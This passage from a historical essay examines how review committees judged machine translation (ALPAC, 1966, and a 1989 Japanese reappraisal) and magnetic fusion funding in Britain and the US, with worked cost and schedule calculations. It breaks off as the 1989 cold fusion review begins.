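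Carroll wanted a method that anyone could apply to any translation. He rejected comprehension tests like those Pfafflin had used at Bell Telephone Laboratories (*Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, 1965), because each text needs its own questions and some sets are harder than others. But an agency could not use his ratings to estimate how much a reader would learn from a poor translation. D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research had tested this in 1965 with output from the US Air Force's translation system. Readers of the raw output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower in physics and 25 percent lower in earth sciences.

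### How ALPAC reported the editing study

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division was already translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by computer, with bilingual staff correcting the output afterward (post-editing). ALPAC did not count this as machine translation, which it defined as getting a useful text by algorithm "without recourse to human translation or editing". This definition allowed it to write that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. Nelson (1967) repeated both the claim and the definition in *Science*, and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

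If people had to correct the machine's output, its value depended on whether correcting was quicker than translating. The committee sent 23 translators two excerpts from the cybernetics book. They translated the 1,135-word excerpt from scratch and corrected a machine translation of the 765-word one. Eight found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one placed it between "easier" and "the same".

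The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both translating and editing. The median speed was 7.6 words a minute for translating and 9.2 for editing, and 12 of the 23 translators were faster at editing. The four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when they edited, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. The committee concluded that editing would probably waste the skills of a good translator.

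Part of this pattern probably comes from the way the committee ranked people. Each translator did each task once, so the top translators included some who had a good day or liked the passage, and they would probably have done worse on any second task. The pattern disappears when the appendix on the study ranks people by editing speed instead. The four fastest editors edited at 11.8 words a minute and translated at 11.5. Another weakness was that everyone translated the same excerpt and edited the other. The study therefore understated the benefit of the machine if the excerpt for editing was harder, and overstated it if that excerpt was easier.

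The committee's study of editing machine translations was inconclusive, and the committee partly acknowledged this in an appendix, where it called its conclusions tentative. Only the appendices reported that as many translators had found editing easier than translating as had found it harder. In the main text, the committee reported that editing had taken as long as translating, added that the Air Force's own figures showed editing to be faster, and quoted at length from a magazine article by R. T. Beyer. Beyer had spent at least as much time editing a machine translation as he would have needed to translate the text from scratch, and he compared the output to pidgin English. Hutchins objects that the committee chose to emphasize the negative side of an inconclusive result.

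### Which human translation to compare

Agencies could buy human translation from several sources, so how well machine translation compared depended on which one ALPAC chose as the baseline. The committee took most of its figures from the consultants Arthur D. Little, who had studied the Air Force's costs.

| Source of translation | Approximate cost per 1,000 Russian words |
| --- | --- |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 |
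| Air Force machine output, post-edited | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |

Machine translation cost less than the Air Force's own translators but more than the other human translation services. The committee used the cheapest of these, the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), as its comparison and asked in its report why the Air Force did not use it. This was the right baseline for a buyer if JPRS could do the same work at the same quality.

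The committee exaggerated the difference in price by comparing JPRS's charge of $16 per 1,000 English words with the Air Force's $36 per 1,000 Russian words. It wrote that JPRS could do the job for less than half the price. By the committee's own estimate, 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 English ones, so JPRS's price was $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60 percent of the Air Force's. However, the Air Force figure excluded overhead and the cost of equipment, which the JPRS price covered, so the true ratio may have been lower.

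The evidence on quality was weaker. Seven editors ranked five JPRS translations and five Air Force translations, and the JPRS ones ranked somewhat higher overall. But the two sets were translated from different documents, and one of the Air Force texts was an unedited human draft, which ranked last. Carroll calculated that a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance. The main text reports only that the editors judged the JPRS translations better.

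Speed also favoured JPRS, which promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average, or 44 for urgent documents, mainly because documents queued for editing and production.

### How many readers before the machine loses

The committee made one calculation in which the machine could win. An agency could skip editing altogether and give analysts the raw output. This saves money on translation but costs more in readers' time, and the extra cost grows with every reader. ALPAC put this into a formula for the saving per 1,000 words:

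*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *WN*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ)

*C*ₕ and *C*ₘ are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*ₘ and *T*ₕ are the hours a reader needs for the machine and the human version. The break-even point is the number of readers at which *S* is zero:

*N* = (*C*ₕ − *C*ₘ) / (*W*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ))

The committee compared a human translation at the JPRS price of $21.60 with a machine translation at $7.63. It valued the reader's time at $10 an hour and inferred from Carroll's experiment that raw machine output took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours against 0.08. Machine translation therefore saved $13.97 but added $0.80 in reading time per reader, so the break-even point fell between 17 and 18 readers, which Hutchins rounds up to 20. Since one agency sent 90 percent of its translations to 175 recipients, the committee concluded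 that human translation was far cheaper.

The result depends much more on some inputs than on others, despite its apparent precision. Each row below changes one input and keeps the committee's values for the rest.

| Change | Break-even number of readers |
| --- | --- |
| None (the committee's figures) | 17.5 |
| Correct the reader's hourly cost to $9.09 | 19.2 |
| Count reading time on 1,350 English words for each 1,000 Russian words | 12.9 |
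| Replace JPRS with outside contractors at $32.94 | 31.6 |
| Replace JPRS with a rough dictated translation at half its price (an assumed figure) | 4.0 |
| Remove the cost of typing the Russian text into the computer | 22.6 |
| Make machine translation free | 27.0 |
| Assume that raw output takes 21 percent longer to read, not twice as long | 83 |

The first two changes correct mistakes. The committee divided a salary of $12,000 by 220 working days and got $60 instead of $54.55. It also measured prices per 1,000 Russian words but reading time per 1,000 English words. The errors shift the break-even point in opposite directions, and correcting both puts it at about 14 readers, which does not weaken the committee's conclusion.

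The choice of human translation matters more. The committee wrote that raw machine output ought to be compared with an equally rough human translation, such as an uncorrected dictated one, but it did not know what such a translation would cost. In Carroll's experiment, one of the rapid translations was as readable as the published one. If an agency could have bought such translations for half the JPRS price, machine translation would have been more expensive with as few as four readers.

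Even if computing were free, the break-even point would rise only to 27 readers. Cheaper computing therefore could not make machine translation economical for widely read documents as long as its output took twice as long to read.

The reading penalty is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and the committee had two measurements of it. Carroll's raters timed themselves as they read and scored isolated sentences in random order, some of them nearly unintelligible. Orr and Small timed people reading output from the system the Air Force used, which is closer to an analyst's job, and found them only 21 percent slower. With their figure, the break-even point rises to 83. ALPAC reported Orr and Small's results in its main text but used Carroll's in the formula without explaining why. However, Orr and Small's readers understood much less, so they would have needed more than 21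 percent extra time to learn as much. A fair figure probably lies between the two measurements.

The committee also counted every recipient as a reader. If only one recipient in ten read the text, 175 copies would mean 17.5 readers, and machine translation and JPRS would cost the same on the committee's own figures. With Orr and Small's penalty, machine translation would cost less if fewer than about half of the recipients read the text. ALPAC suspected that many translations went unread and recommended studying the question.

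The ALPAC report calculated that using raw machine output would lose an imaginary agency $1,257,597 a year. The agency had 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian material a day, or 11 million words a year in total. The report also assumed that 90 percent of those words had 175 readers each. But the analysts could get through 11 million words a year only if each word had one reader, and in that case the same formula shows machine output saving the agency about $145,000 a year. The large loss comes from combining the volume of the imaginary agency with the distribution list of a real one.

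This does not show that raw machine output was worth buying. The formula includes the cost of readers' time but not of their mistakes, and misunderstanding a quarter of a technical paper may cost more than a few minutes of salary. ALPAC knew of two attempts to give analysts unedited output, and both had failed. Poor quality was a stronger reason for its verdict than the break-even figure. That figure made the verdict look like the result of a calculation, but it depended on a reading penalty and a readership that nobody had properly measured.

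The committee published its formula and every input, so a reader can find these problems by hand. Someone commissioning a review today could also ask for a table showing how much the answer changes with each uncertain input.

### The sentences from 1954

The committee also compared machine translation with its own past. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had shown a computer translating Russian sentences into good English, and newspapers had reported it widely. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), the six rules were enough for the roughly sixty sentences the organizers had given the machine. Léon Dostert of Georgetown estimated that scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

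ALPAC printed four systems' recent translations of an article on space biology, all of them hard to read. For one Russian word, one system printed both possible meanings, "onion" and "bow", and another system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed a dozen of the 1954 sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and told readers that comparing the two would be instructive, since the earlier output was more readable.

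Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1954 program could translate only the sentences it was built for, while the later systems translated an article they had not been prepared for, without additions to their dictionaries. Two of the four later systems were still prototypes, which the committee did not mention. One of these was a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force and the European Commission later used.

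A test of progress would have used the same text for the old and new systems. The committee could have used the newer systems to translate the 1954 sentences, or considered that the 1954 program, with its 250-word vocabulary, would have failed on almost every word of an article on space biology.

The committee did describe the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and called the early results deceptively encouraging. The comparison is good evidence that a successful demonstration on chosen sentences is a poor guide to performance on general text, and Dostert's hundred rules show how badly the demonstration had misled even an expert. A reader glancing from one set of sentences to the other could easily have thought that ten years of research had made translation worse, but the comparison is not evidence of that.

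### A Japanese committee asks about other users

In *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association (JEIDA) went through ALPAC's findings one by one from a Japanese perspective. JEIDA presented it that April at its own forum, and the program, *Harmonizing Human Beings And Computers in Translation* (1989), lists an opening address from the trade ministry.

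ALPAC had studied people who wanted to read Russian in English, whereas JEIDA surveyed companies that mostly had to write for foreigners. Translation from Japanese into English made up 47 percent of the work, and English into Japanese 43 percent. About half of the material was product manuals and catalogues. The American panel JTEC later also found that Japan valued machine translation both for taking in information and for sending it out.

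The supply of suitable translators also depended on the customer. ALPAC's experts preferred translators who wrote in their native language, and an American agency buying English translations could easily find them. Japanese companies needed translations into English, but 90 percent of the translators in Japan were Japanese, and JEIDA found the native-speaker rule often hard to follow. This difficulty had nothing to do with computers, and a Japanese committee would presumably have faced it in 1966.

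JEIDA compared machine translation with the prices that Japanese translation companies charged. Human translation of a page from English into Japanese cost about ¥2,550, while rough machine output cost ¥180 and machine translation with editing cost ¥2,100. From Japanese into English, human translation cost ¥3,600, rough machine output ¥360 and edited machine translation ¥2,700. Edited machine translation was 18 to 25 percent cheaper than human translation, whereas ALPAC had found it more expensive than the human translation that ALPAC preferred. JEIDA warned that providers were still experimenting and that these might not become standard prices.

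JEIDA's report concluded that ALPAC's 1966 report, read as a forecast, had been mistaken about both demand and technology. JEIDA's own estimate of demand was shaky. Only 119 of 1,874 companies gave usable answers, and JEIDA scaled up those of 91 large corporations to 20,000 organizations, as though the rest translated as much. The resulting national market of about ¥800 billion a year is probably much too high, but even a tenth of it would have been over half a billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time. ALPAC had put all translation in the United States at about $22 million a year in the mid-1960s, and inflation explains only part of the gap.

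The association also had an interest in the answer, since many Japanese electronics companies were developing or selling translation systems. It nevertheless noted that buyers had reportedly returned many of the more than 4,000 systems sold and left others idle. Users complained that the machines did far less than salesmen had promised.

Comparing the two reviews cannot isolate the effect of framing, because computers and software improved in the 23 years between them. But ALPAC already knew of another customer for translation, the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which had to translate among French, German, Italian and Dutch. The committee praised the glossaries that the Community's computers produced, but never asked whether the Community's need for translation was the same as Washington's. Considering other customers' needs would probably not have justified using the raw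 machine output of 1965, which was poor for any reader. But it could have strengthened the case for long-term research, whose practical value the committee doubted because it had found no pressing need.

### What ALPAC got right

The committee was right that machine translation was poor. Carroll's ratings, Orr and Small's reading tests and the printed samples all support that judgment, and Hutchins, a careful critic of the committee, agrees that its scepticism was justified. He also credits it with recognizing the need for more basic research in computational linguistics.

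The ALPAC report was right to count the reader's time as a cost of translation, even if it measured that time badly. A buyer who compares only production costs will favour the cheaper translation even when it takes longer to read.

The ALPAC report's best practical advice concerned tools for translators. The West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim had tested computer-made glossaries that listed a document's technical terms in the order in which they appeared. Two translators worked on the same text, one with a glossary and one with ordinary dictionaries, then swapped methods for another text. A second pair repeated the test. The translators took 66 percent longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. Four translators are a small sample, but because they swapped methods, the test was better designed than ALPAC's own editing study. JEIDA took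 up the same idea 23 years later and expected professionals to work with electronic dictionaries and machine translation on one screen.

The report's recommendations were milder than its reputation. ALPAC recommended funding for linguistics and for nine kinds of practical work, including ways to evaluate translations, faster human translation and comparisons of machine aids. It declined to say how much the government should spend on improving translation, and it never told the agencies to stop funding machine translation research.

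The ALPAC committee thought it very unlikely that useful machine translation would come quickly, but wrote that nobody could guarantee this. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, as saying that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the basic knowledge needed for it. In 1989, JEIDA still found that machines could translate sentences with a fairly simple structure and that people had to correct most of the rest.

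## Choosing the time horizon: reviews of magnetic fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms, as the sun does. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but it burns usefully only at about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons, and researchers use magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls. The most successful magnetic design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed. A plasma reaches scientific breakeven when its fusion reactions release about as much energy as was used to heat it. A power plant would have to release much more energy than that, run for long periods, make its own tritium and withstand years of bombardment by neutrons.

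ALPAC could ask whether machine translation would be useful soon, but nobody expected a fusion plant within a few years. Reviewers of fusion have therefore had to decide how far ahead to look and how much funding to assume over that period.

### Britain sets fusion against the fast breeder

In 1966 the UK Atomic Energy Authority was spending about £4 million a year on fusion and plasma physics at its Culham laboratory near Oxford. Hansard (1966), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Authority's chairman had appointed a working party to review the laboratory's program and make recommendations. The Minister of Technology, Tony Benn, had already told MPs in a written answer that the report would be internal and unpublished (Hansard, 1966).

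Two of the reviewers, Lighthill and Frank Jones of the electronics company Mullard, wrote a sceptical minority report. Agar found it among Lighthill's papers.

On 26 July 1967 Benn announced that Britain's fusion research would shrink by about 10 percent a year for five years. He argued that fission power had advanced quickly since the research began, and that the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, showed "real promise" (Hansard, 1967). He compared this progress with the earliest period when fusion could conceivably contribute, and said the comparison led "inevitably" to a substantial cut. He promised to look again in five years.

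The time horizon decided the verdict here because it determined what fusion had to compete with. If the question was where Britain would get cheap electricity in the next couple of decades, the competitor was the breeder reactor, and engineers were already building a prototype. Benn gave no date for fusion in his statement and didn't need to, because any plausible date was later than the breeder's.

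David Price, an opposition MP, saw that fusion's time horizon also determined who should pay for it. In July he asked why, if fusion was too distant for the Atomic Energy Authority, Culham should not become a separate national institution, possibly connected with Oxford University. In November he argued that such a long-term project belonged with the Science Research Council, and Benn conceded that this was "an arguable borderline case" (Hansard (1967)). Benn kept the laboratory under the Authority because the government had started fusion research to find another source of nuclear power. He had also judged Culham as an energy program when he cut it. Yet in July, when an MP asked why he had not waited for a select committee's report before making the cut, he answered that the committee was studying reactors, whereas fusion was "pure research" with no reactor in view.

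Outsiders could not check the working party's reasoning. In a debate on 26 March 1968, Airey Neave, whose constituents worked at Culham, complained that the working party had spent only one day there and had not consulted the staff. Jeremy Bray, the junior minister, replied that it had found cheap fusion power more difficult than people had thought in 1960, when the Authority set up the laboratory. He added that a "powerful body of opinion" had wanted to close the work down altogether, but declined to say whose opinion it was (Hansard (1968)). Neave had only the minister's conclusions, without the kind of printed inputs that had let readers find ALPAC's errors.

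Bray's figures showed that the professional staff had already fallen from 260 to 245, and Neave understood that it would fall to 132 by 1972. Benn had told the House that Britain would keep a leading position. Neave doubted this, putting Britain's share of the world's effort at a tenth, falling to a twentieth. The spending figures in Hansard (1967) give his doubts some support. The United States was spending about £14 million a year, Germany £4 million and France £3 million.

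Both parts of Benn's comparison soon looked different. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced that tokamaks confined plasma far better than other designs, and Britain never built a commercial fast breeder. The working party could hardly have foreseen either outcome, but its time horizon made the decision depend on forecasts about both fusion and the fast breeder.

Bray's defence of the smaller program has held up better than the comparison. He said the program would keep Britain in touch with work abroad and could be expanded if circumstances changed. Culham survived, and Europe later built its largest tokamak there, the Joint European Torus (JET).

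### Five plans and four dates

American officials approached the date differently. In July 1976, after the oil crisis had increased fusion funding, the Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The agency's own fusion division wrote the plan, so it was not an outside review, but later reviewers used it as a reference point.

The planners declined to give one date for a demonstration power plant, which would make electricity and lead directly to commercial plants. They wrote that the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding "are finally decided by others". They therefore drew up five plans, called Logics, and gave a date for all but the slowest, which might never produce a plant. The averages below are the planners' totals divided by the number of fiscal years from 1978 to the plant's opening.

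| Plan | How the program would run | Demonstration plant opens | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total | No average |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
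| Logic IV | Many problems are tackled at once | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request is met immediately | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

The opening date also depended on physics. Under Logic III, the planners' reference case, the earliest opening was 1998. In 1979 they would rate the results from tokamaks as good, fair or poor. If they then chose to wait until 1983 to pick a design for the next large machine, the opening could slip to 2004.

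Logics II, III and IV cost almost the same in total, because the government would buy much the same machines for each. Logic II, the slowest, was the most expensive of the three. It needed less money for construction, but the government would have to keep laboratories running for 28 years, compared with 16 under Logic IV.

### What a smaller budget does to the date

The date was sensitive to funding because running costs took up most of the budget, as the Logic II figures show. The planners allowed $5.1 billion for building the experiments and the demonstration plant, and another $11.1 billion for operations and equipment over the 28 years, or about $398 million a year. With an average annual budget of $580 million, that left $182 million a year for construction, so spending the $5.1 billion would take 28 years.

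If *K* is the cost of construction, *B* the annual budget and *R* the annual running cost, the number of years is

*T* = *K* / (*B* − *R*)

A cut in the budget comes entirely out of construction if the laboratories stay open, so a small cut has a large effect.

| Annual budget (1978 dollars) | Left for construction | Years needed | Plant opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $580 million | $182 million | 28 | 2005 |
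| $522 million (10 percent less) | $124 million | 41 | 2018 |
| $464 million (20 percent less) | $66 million | 77 | 2054 |
| $398 million (31 percent less) | Nothing | No limit | Never |

Cutting the budget by a tenth delays the plant by thirteen years, and cutting it by just under a third means the plant never opens, even though the government still spends $398 million a year. Logic I could thus cost money indefinitely without producing a power system.

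This calculation is cruder than the plan, in which running costs started low and rose over time. Managers could also close old machines to pay for new ones. These differences would change "never" to a late date, but closing machines would also end experiments whose results the designers of the next machine were waiting for, which limited the savings.

Government funding for fusion always fell well short of Logic II. In March 1990, eight leaders of American fusion research estimated the cost of the 1976 program at about $36 billion in 1990 dollars, including $3 billion spent before it began (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990, *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*). By the end of fiscal year 1990 the total spent was about $11 billion, so the government had provided about $8 billion of the remaining $33 billion, or a quarter. Under Logic II it would have provided more than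 a third by then, and under Logic III nearly 60 percent. Annual funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to less than half its 1977 level.

### A review that looked decades ahead

Congress had meanwhile replaced a range of dates with a single target in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The Act called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort and a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, writes that the government never carried out the Act's provisions, because the energy crisis was ending and the Reagan administration had other priorities. One provision did take effect, the requirement that a panel review the program at least every three years.

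The second of those reviews, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion*, appeared in 1986. Joseph Gavin, a retired president of the aircraft maker Grumman, chaired the panel. Its members included the head of fusion research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Melvin Gottlieb, a former director of the Princeton fusion laboratory. The panel met on six days and heard 23 speakers, some of them critics.

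The panel endorsed the program's direction and plan after three years of cuts. It asked for extra money to build the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a machine intended to produce a burning plasma, which is kept hot by its own fusion reactions. The panel set no date for a power plant. It justified the work by the uncertainty of energy supplies "early in the next century" and by plasma physics' contributions to science, industry and defence. It thought the field deserved substantial funding for these contributions alone.

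The Energy Research Advisory Board, which would review cold fusion two years later, forwarded the report to the Secretary of Energy in February 1987. In an accompanying letter, the Board observed that the department's plan no longer explicitly extended to a prototype plant, although the Act had called for one by 2000. The Board also declined to compare costs, writing that fusion was at an early stage and it was "not realistic" to compare its economics with those of sources it might compete with decades later.

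That reasonable position about costs is the opposite of Benn's. Because the British decision used a near time horizon, fusion had a rival and its program was cut. The American reviewers used a distant horizon, which made cost comparisons impossible, so they could judge the program only on its progress.

But the reviewers did consider some drawbacks of rival energy sources. They cited the Chernobyl accident seven months earlier, the dispute over fission waste and the possible effects of carbon dioxide as reasons why fusion might be needed. They acknowledged that nobody could yet extrapolate these concerns into the future, but still counted them in fusion's favour while leaving its own possible cost for later.

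In its letter, the Board said it had not discussed priorities or budget levels for fusion or any other energy source. Its endorsement of the program therefore gave the Secretary little help in deciding what to cut to pay for it.

### A plant by 2025

Three years later the department wanted more definite advice, so it asked a panel to judge a draft policy for both magnetic fusion and inertial fusion, in which lasers or particle beams compress a pellet of fuel. The charter gave the panel ten months to set out goals, a strategy, decision points and funding levels. The panel also had to say whether the country could build burning plasma devices and collaborate internationally within current budgets.

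The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) proposed a demonstration plant operating by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. The committee, led by the former presidential science adviser Guyford Stever, called the program aggressive and the goal "reasonable and attainable". It wanted the United States to build the Compact Ignition Tokamak and to join the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union in the engineering design of ITER, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor.

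The sponsor intervened openly between the draft and the final report. Stever sent an interim report on 23 July 1990. The Secretary of Energy, Admiral James Watkins, replied the next day that an ideal path might raise expectations that the budget could not meet. He asked whether fusion could compete with advanced fission reactors, and how much the country would lose if it had to give up any particular milestone. The committee printed his letter and its answers as an appendix, which let readers see what the sponsor wanted in a way that readers of Lighthill's report on AI could not.

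The committee admitted that, as far as anyone could project in 1990, electricity from coal or fission would probably be cheaper than electricity from fusion, but it thought fusion's advantages in safety and waste might make up the difference. It said a valid comparison with fission would have to wait until the public's attitude to fission was clear. The committee gave this assessment because Watkins had asked for it, and it was more candid than the Board's refusal in 1987.

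The committee added a smaller budget alongside the one it recommended. The table gives both for magnetic fusion, in millions of 1990 dollars. Spending in fiscal year 1990 was $318 million.

| Fiscal year | Recommended budget | Constrained budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 420 | 385 |
| 1993 | 475 | 435 |
| 1994 | 570 | 450 |
| 1995 | 590 | 470 |
| 1996 | 620 | 470 |

Even the constrained budget meant an increase of almost half over six years. The committee warned that the plant would probably open after 2025 under this budget, but did not say how long after. Stever wrote in his covering letter that without the first money for new facilities, fusion would be "only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives".

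The committee would not rank its two big projects, the Compact Ignition Tokamak and ITER. It concluded that dropping either would be unwise, because ITER depended on answers about burning plasma that the Compact Ignition Tokamak would provide. The argument was technically sound, but Watkins had asked what he should give up if he had to give up something. The United States never built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, and it left ITER in 1998. Nobody knows whether a clear choice in 1990 would have saved one of them.

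### How a conditional date became a broken promise

In 1976 the reference plan put a demonstration plant 22 years away, and in 1990 the Stever committee put it 35 years away. Anyone who compared only the dates would have concluded that fusion was going backwards.

Baldwin and colleagues reported that the power gain of fusion experiments, the ratio of fusion power produced to heating power supplied, had risen more than ten-thousandfold in fifteen years. In 1988 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached an equivalent gain of about 0.5, and JET later reached about 0.8. "Equivalent" means that the researchers used pure deuterium, which is easier to handle, and calculated what the same plasma would have yielded with tritium.

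The money still needed had also fallen. The 1976 planners needed about $33 billion in 1990 dollars, whereas Baldwin and colleagues expected to need another $18 billion. Part of the difference came from assuming that other countries would share the cost. On the older estimate, $25 billion remained. But the expected wait for fusion had grown because funding was arriving so slowly. Baldwin and colleagues wanted about $600 million a year and expected a plant by about 2020. At the 1990 rate of $318 million a year, spending the remaining $18 billion would have taken until 2047.

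The funding condition dropped out of sight in stages. The planners of 1976 had offered four dates at four prices, and the Act of 1980 kept one date and one price. When the money did not arrive, the date remained in law. The Stever committee stated its funding condition plainly, but its covering letter put the dates 2025 and 2040 near the top and the warning about money lower down. A date is easier to repeat than a schedule of annual budgets. Congress and the White House set the budget, but the researchers were blamed for the delay.

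Dean makes the strongest case that money was the cause. He compares the 1976 funding curves with the budgets that followed and argues that ignition would probably have been achieved by 2004 if the government had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak. He is not a neutral witness, since he chaired the committee that prepared the 1976 plan, was one of Baldwin's co-authors in 1990 and was writing for Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion. His funding figures are consistent with the other documents, but his claim about ignition is a guess because the tokamak was never built.

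A forecast that depends on a budget cannot be tested if the budget never arrives. Governments did fund some parts of the fusion plans, and the results have been mixed. The Stever committee expected TFTR to produce more than 10 megawatts once it used tritium, in experiments in 1993 and 1994. By the mid-1990s TFTR and JET had each exceeded 10 megawatts. ITER's partners eventually agreed to build it in France and paid for it, but it is years behind its own schedule. More money in the 1980s would almost certainly have brought the demonstration plant closer, but the 1998 date for the plant probably also understated the engineering difficulties.

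The reviewers also bear some responsibility for the budgets they assumed. Watkins had told the Stever committee that research money was very tight, but the committee still based its headline date on the budget nearly doubling in six years. The date was accurate for that budget but not very useful, because the funding was unlikely. The committee could also have given a date for a constrained budget and a forecast for no increase, much as the planners of 1976 had done. A Secretary who saw 2025, 2035 and "never" side by side would have known what to expect from each budget.

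### From energy program to science program

The department's advisers worked through budget scenarios again in 1992. In 1995 a panel of the President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology, chaired by the physicist John Holdren, reviewed the whole program. The panel found the department's plan for a demonstration plant reasonable but did not expect the government to pay for it, so it focused mostly on a cheaper strategy costing about $320 million a year. This strategy kept domestic research on plasma science and technology, a jointly funded international ignition experiment, and a shared program on materials that would not become highly radioactive.

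Holdren's panel tried to avoid the Stever committee's mistake by starting from a budget it thought the government would accept. Congress gave fusion $244 million for fiscal year 1996, about three-quarters of what the panel had planned for and a third less than the previous year's $365 million. According to Dean, Congress had lost patience with the delays to ITER, whose partners could not agree to start construction. The Stever committee had recommended $620 million for the same year, or $470 million under its constrained budget, both in 1990 dollars.

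Congress also told the department to stop running fusion as a development program with a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department's fusion advisers responded with a "restructured fusion energy sciences program" that had no target date for a demonstration plant. The department then reconstituted the advisory committee, removing most of its industry members and adding "Sciences" to its name. After another budget cut, to $225 million, fusion researchers met at Leesburg, Virginia, in October 1996 and agreed on new aims. They put plasma physics first, followed by the search for affordable routes to fusion energy and the study of burning plasmas with other countries.

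The change moved the program from the energy account of the federal budget to the science account. The White House budget office at first proposed cutting all the remaining engineering work, since a science program had no obvious need for it. The office relented when researchers argued that the science depended on some of the technology. TFTR, the largest American fusion experiment, shut down in 1997.

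In October 1999 Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget for the White House, told a meeting of fusion researchers that his office now saw fusion "as a science program and not an energy technology program". It would judge fusion by the excellence of the research, as it judged high energy physics. The Department of Energy had already asked the National Research Council, in 1997, to assess the quality of the research, and in 2001 the Council found the science "easily on a par" with other leading areas of physical science. The Council's committee assessed plasma science but not the engineering of power plants.

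The program would have failed every year if it had still been judged on when it could deliver a plant. With a budget of $244 million it had no credible date for one, and by the 1976 plan's calculations it might never have had one. It passed under the new goal, which did not depend on a date, and its budget stayed close to $230 million for the rest of the decade. The new goal probably kept the program alive by giving it a reason to continue, though the evidence is circumstantial. The budget cut came before the new goal, so the goal cannot have caused it, and the laboratories had supporters in Congress who might have protected some of the money anyway.

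It also had drawbacks, which Dean thought outweighed its benefits. In 2004 he described the engineering side of the program as a skeleton of what it had been, and complained that official statements still implied a serious effort to develop fusion electricity. In 1997 another presidential panel under Holdren had called $230 million too low and recommended $328 million by 2003, but funding stayed roughly flat. Researchers drew up a new roadmap in the late 1990s with no timetable.

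Price had suggested a similar change for Culham in 1967, when he asked Benn to move the laboratory to the Science Research Council. Benn kept fusion under the energy authority and halved the program. The American program lost a third of its funding before it changed its purpose, and little afterwards. The two countries made their cuts for different reasons, so the comparison cannot show that Price's plan would have spared Culham. In both countries, though, the experiments looked respectable as physics even when they looked premature as a source of electricity.

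### After 2025

The year 2025 passed without a demonstration plant in the United States. Britain aims to have a prototype power plant supplying the grid in the 2040s. The Atomic Energy Authority is leading the design program at Culham Campus, and the plant would be built at West Burton in Nottinghamshire.

The American program is also promising electricity again. In October 2025 the Department of Energy published a roadmap for fusion science and technology that aims to put commercial fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s, and in November it announced a new Office of Fusion. The roadmap did not commit the department to a specific level of funding.

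## Choosing the standard of proof: reviews of cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, while magnetic fusion researchers were still short of money for their next large machine, the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. One of their electrodes was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium, and they believed that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside it. They claimed that the heat output was about four times the electrical power they put in, and that they had detected neutrons, a normal product of fusion.

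Requests for public money followed within weeks. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, published that December, the president of the University of Utah suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute. A House subcommittee agreed to move $5 million from magnetic fusion to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. President Bush asked the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg for a briefing. Seaborg admitted that the findings baffled him and urged the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, to appoint a panel.

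### Six months and six laboratories

Watkins wrote to the Energy Research Advisory Board on 24 April. In the letter, reproduced in the board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), he asked for a review of the experiments and theory, a list of research that might show what processes were involved, and advice on what the department should do to understand the phenomena and develop their practical uses. He wanted an interim report on the experiments and theory by 31 July and a final report by 15 November. He did not say how strong the evidence had to be or who had to supply it, so the panel decided both.

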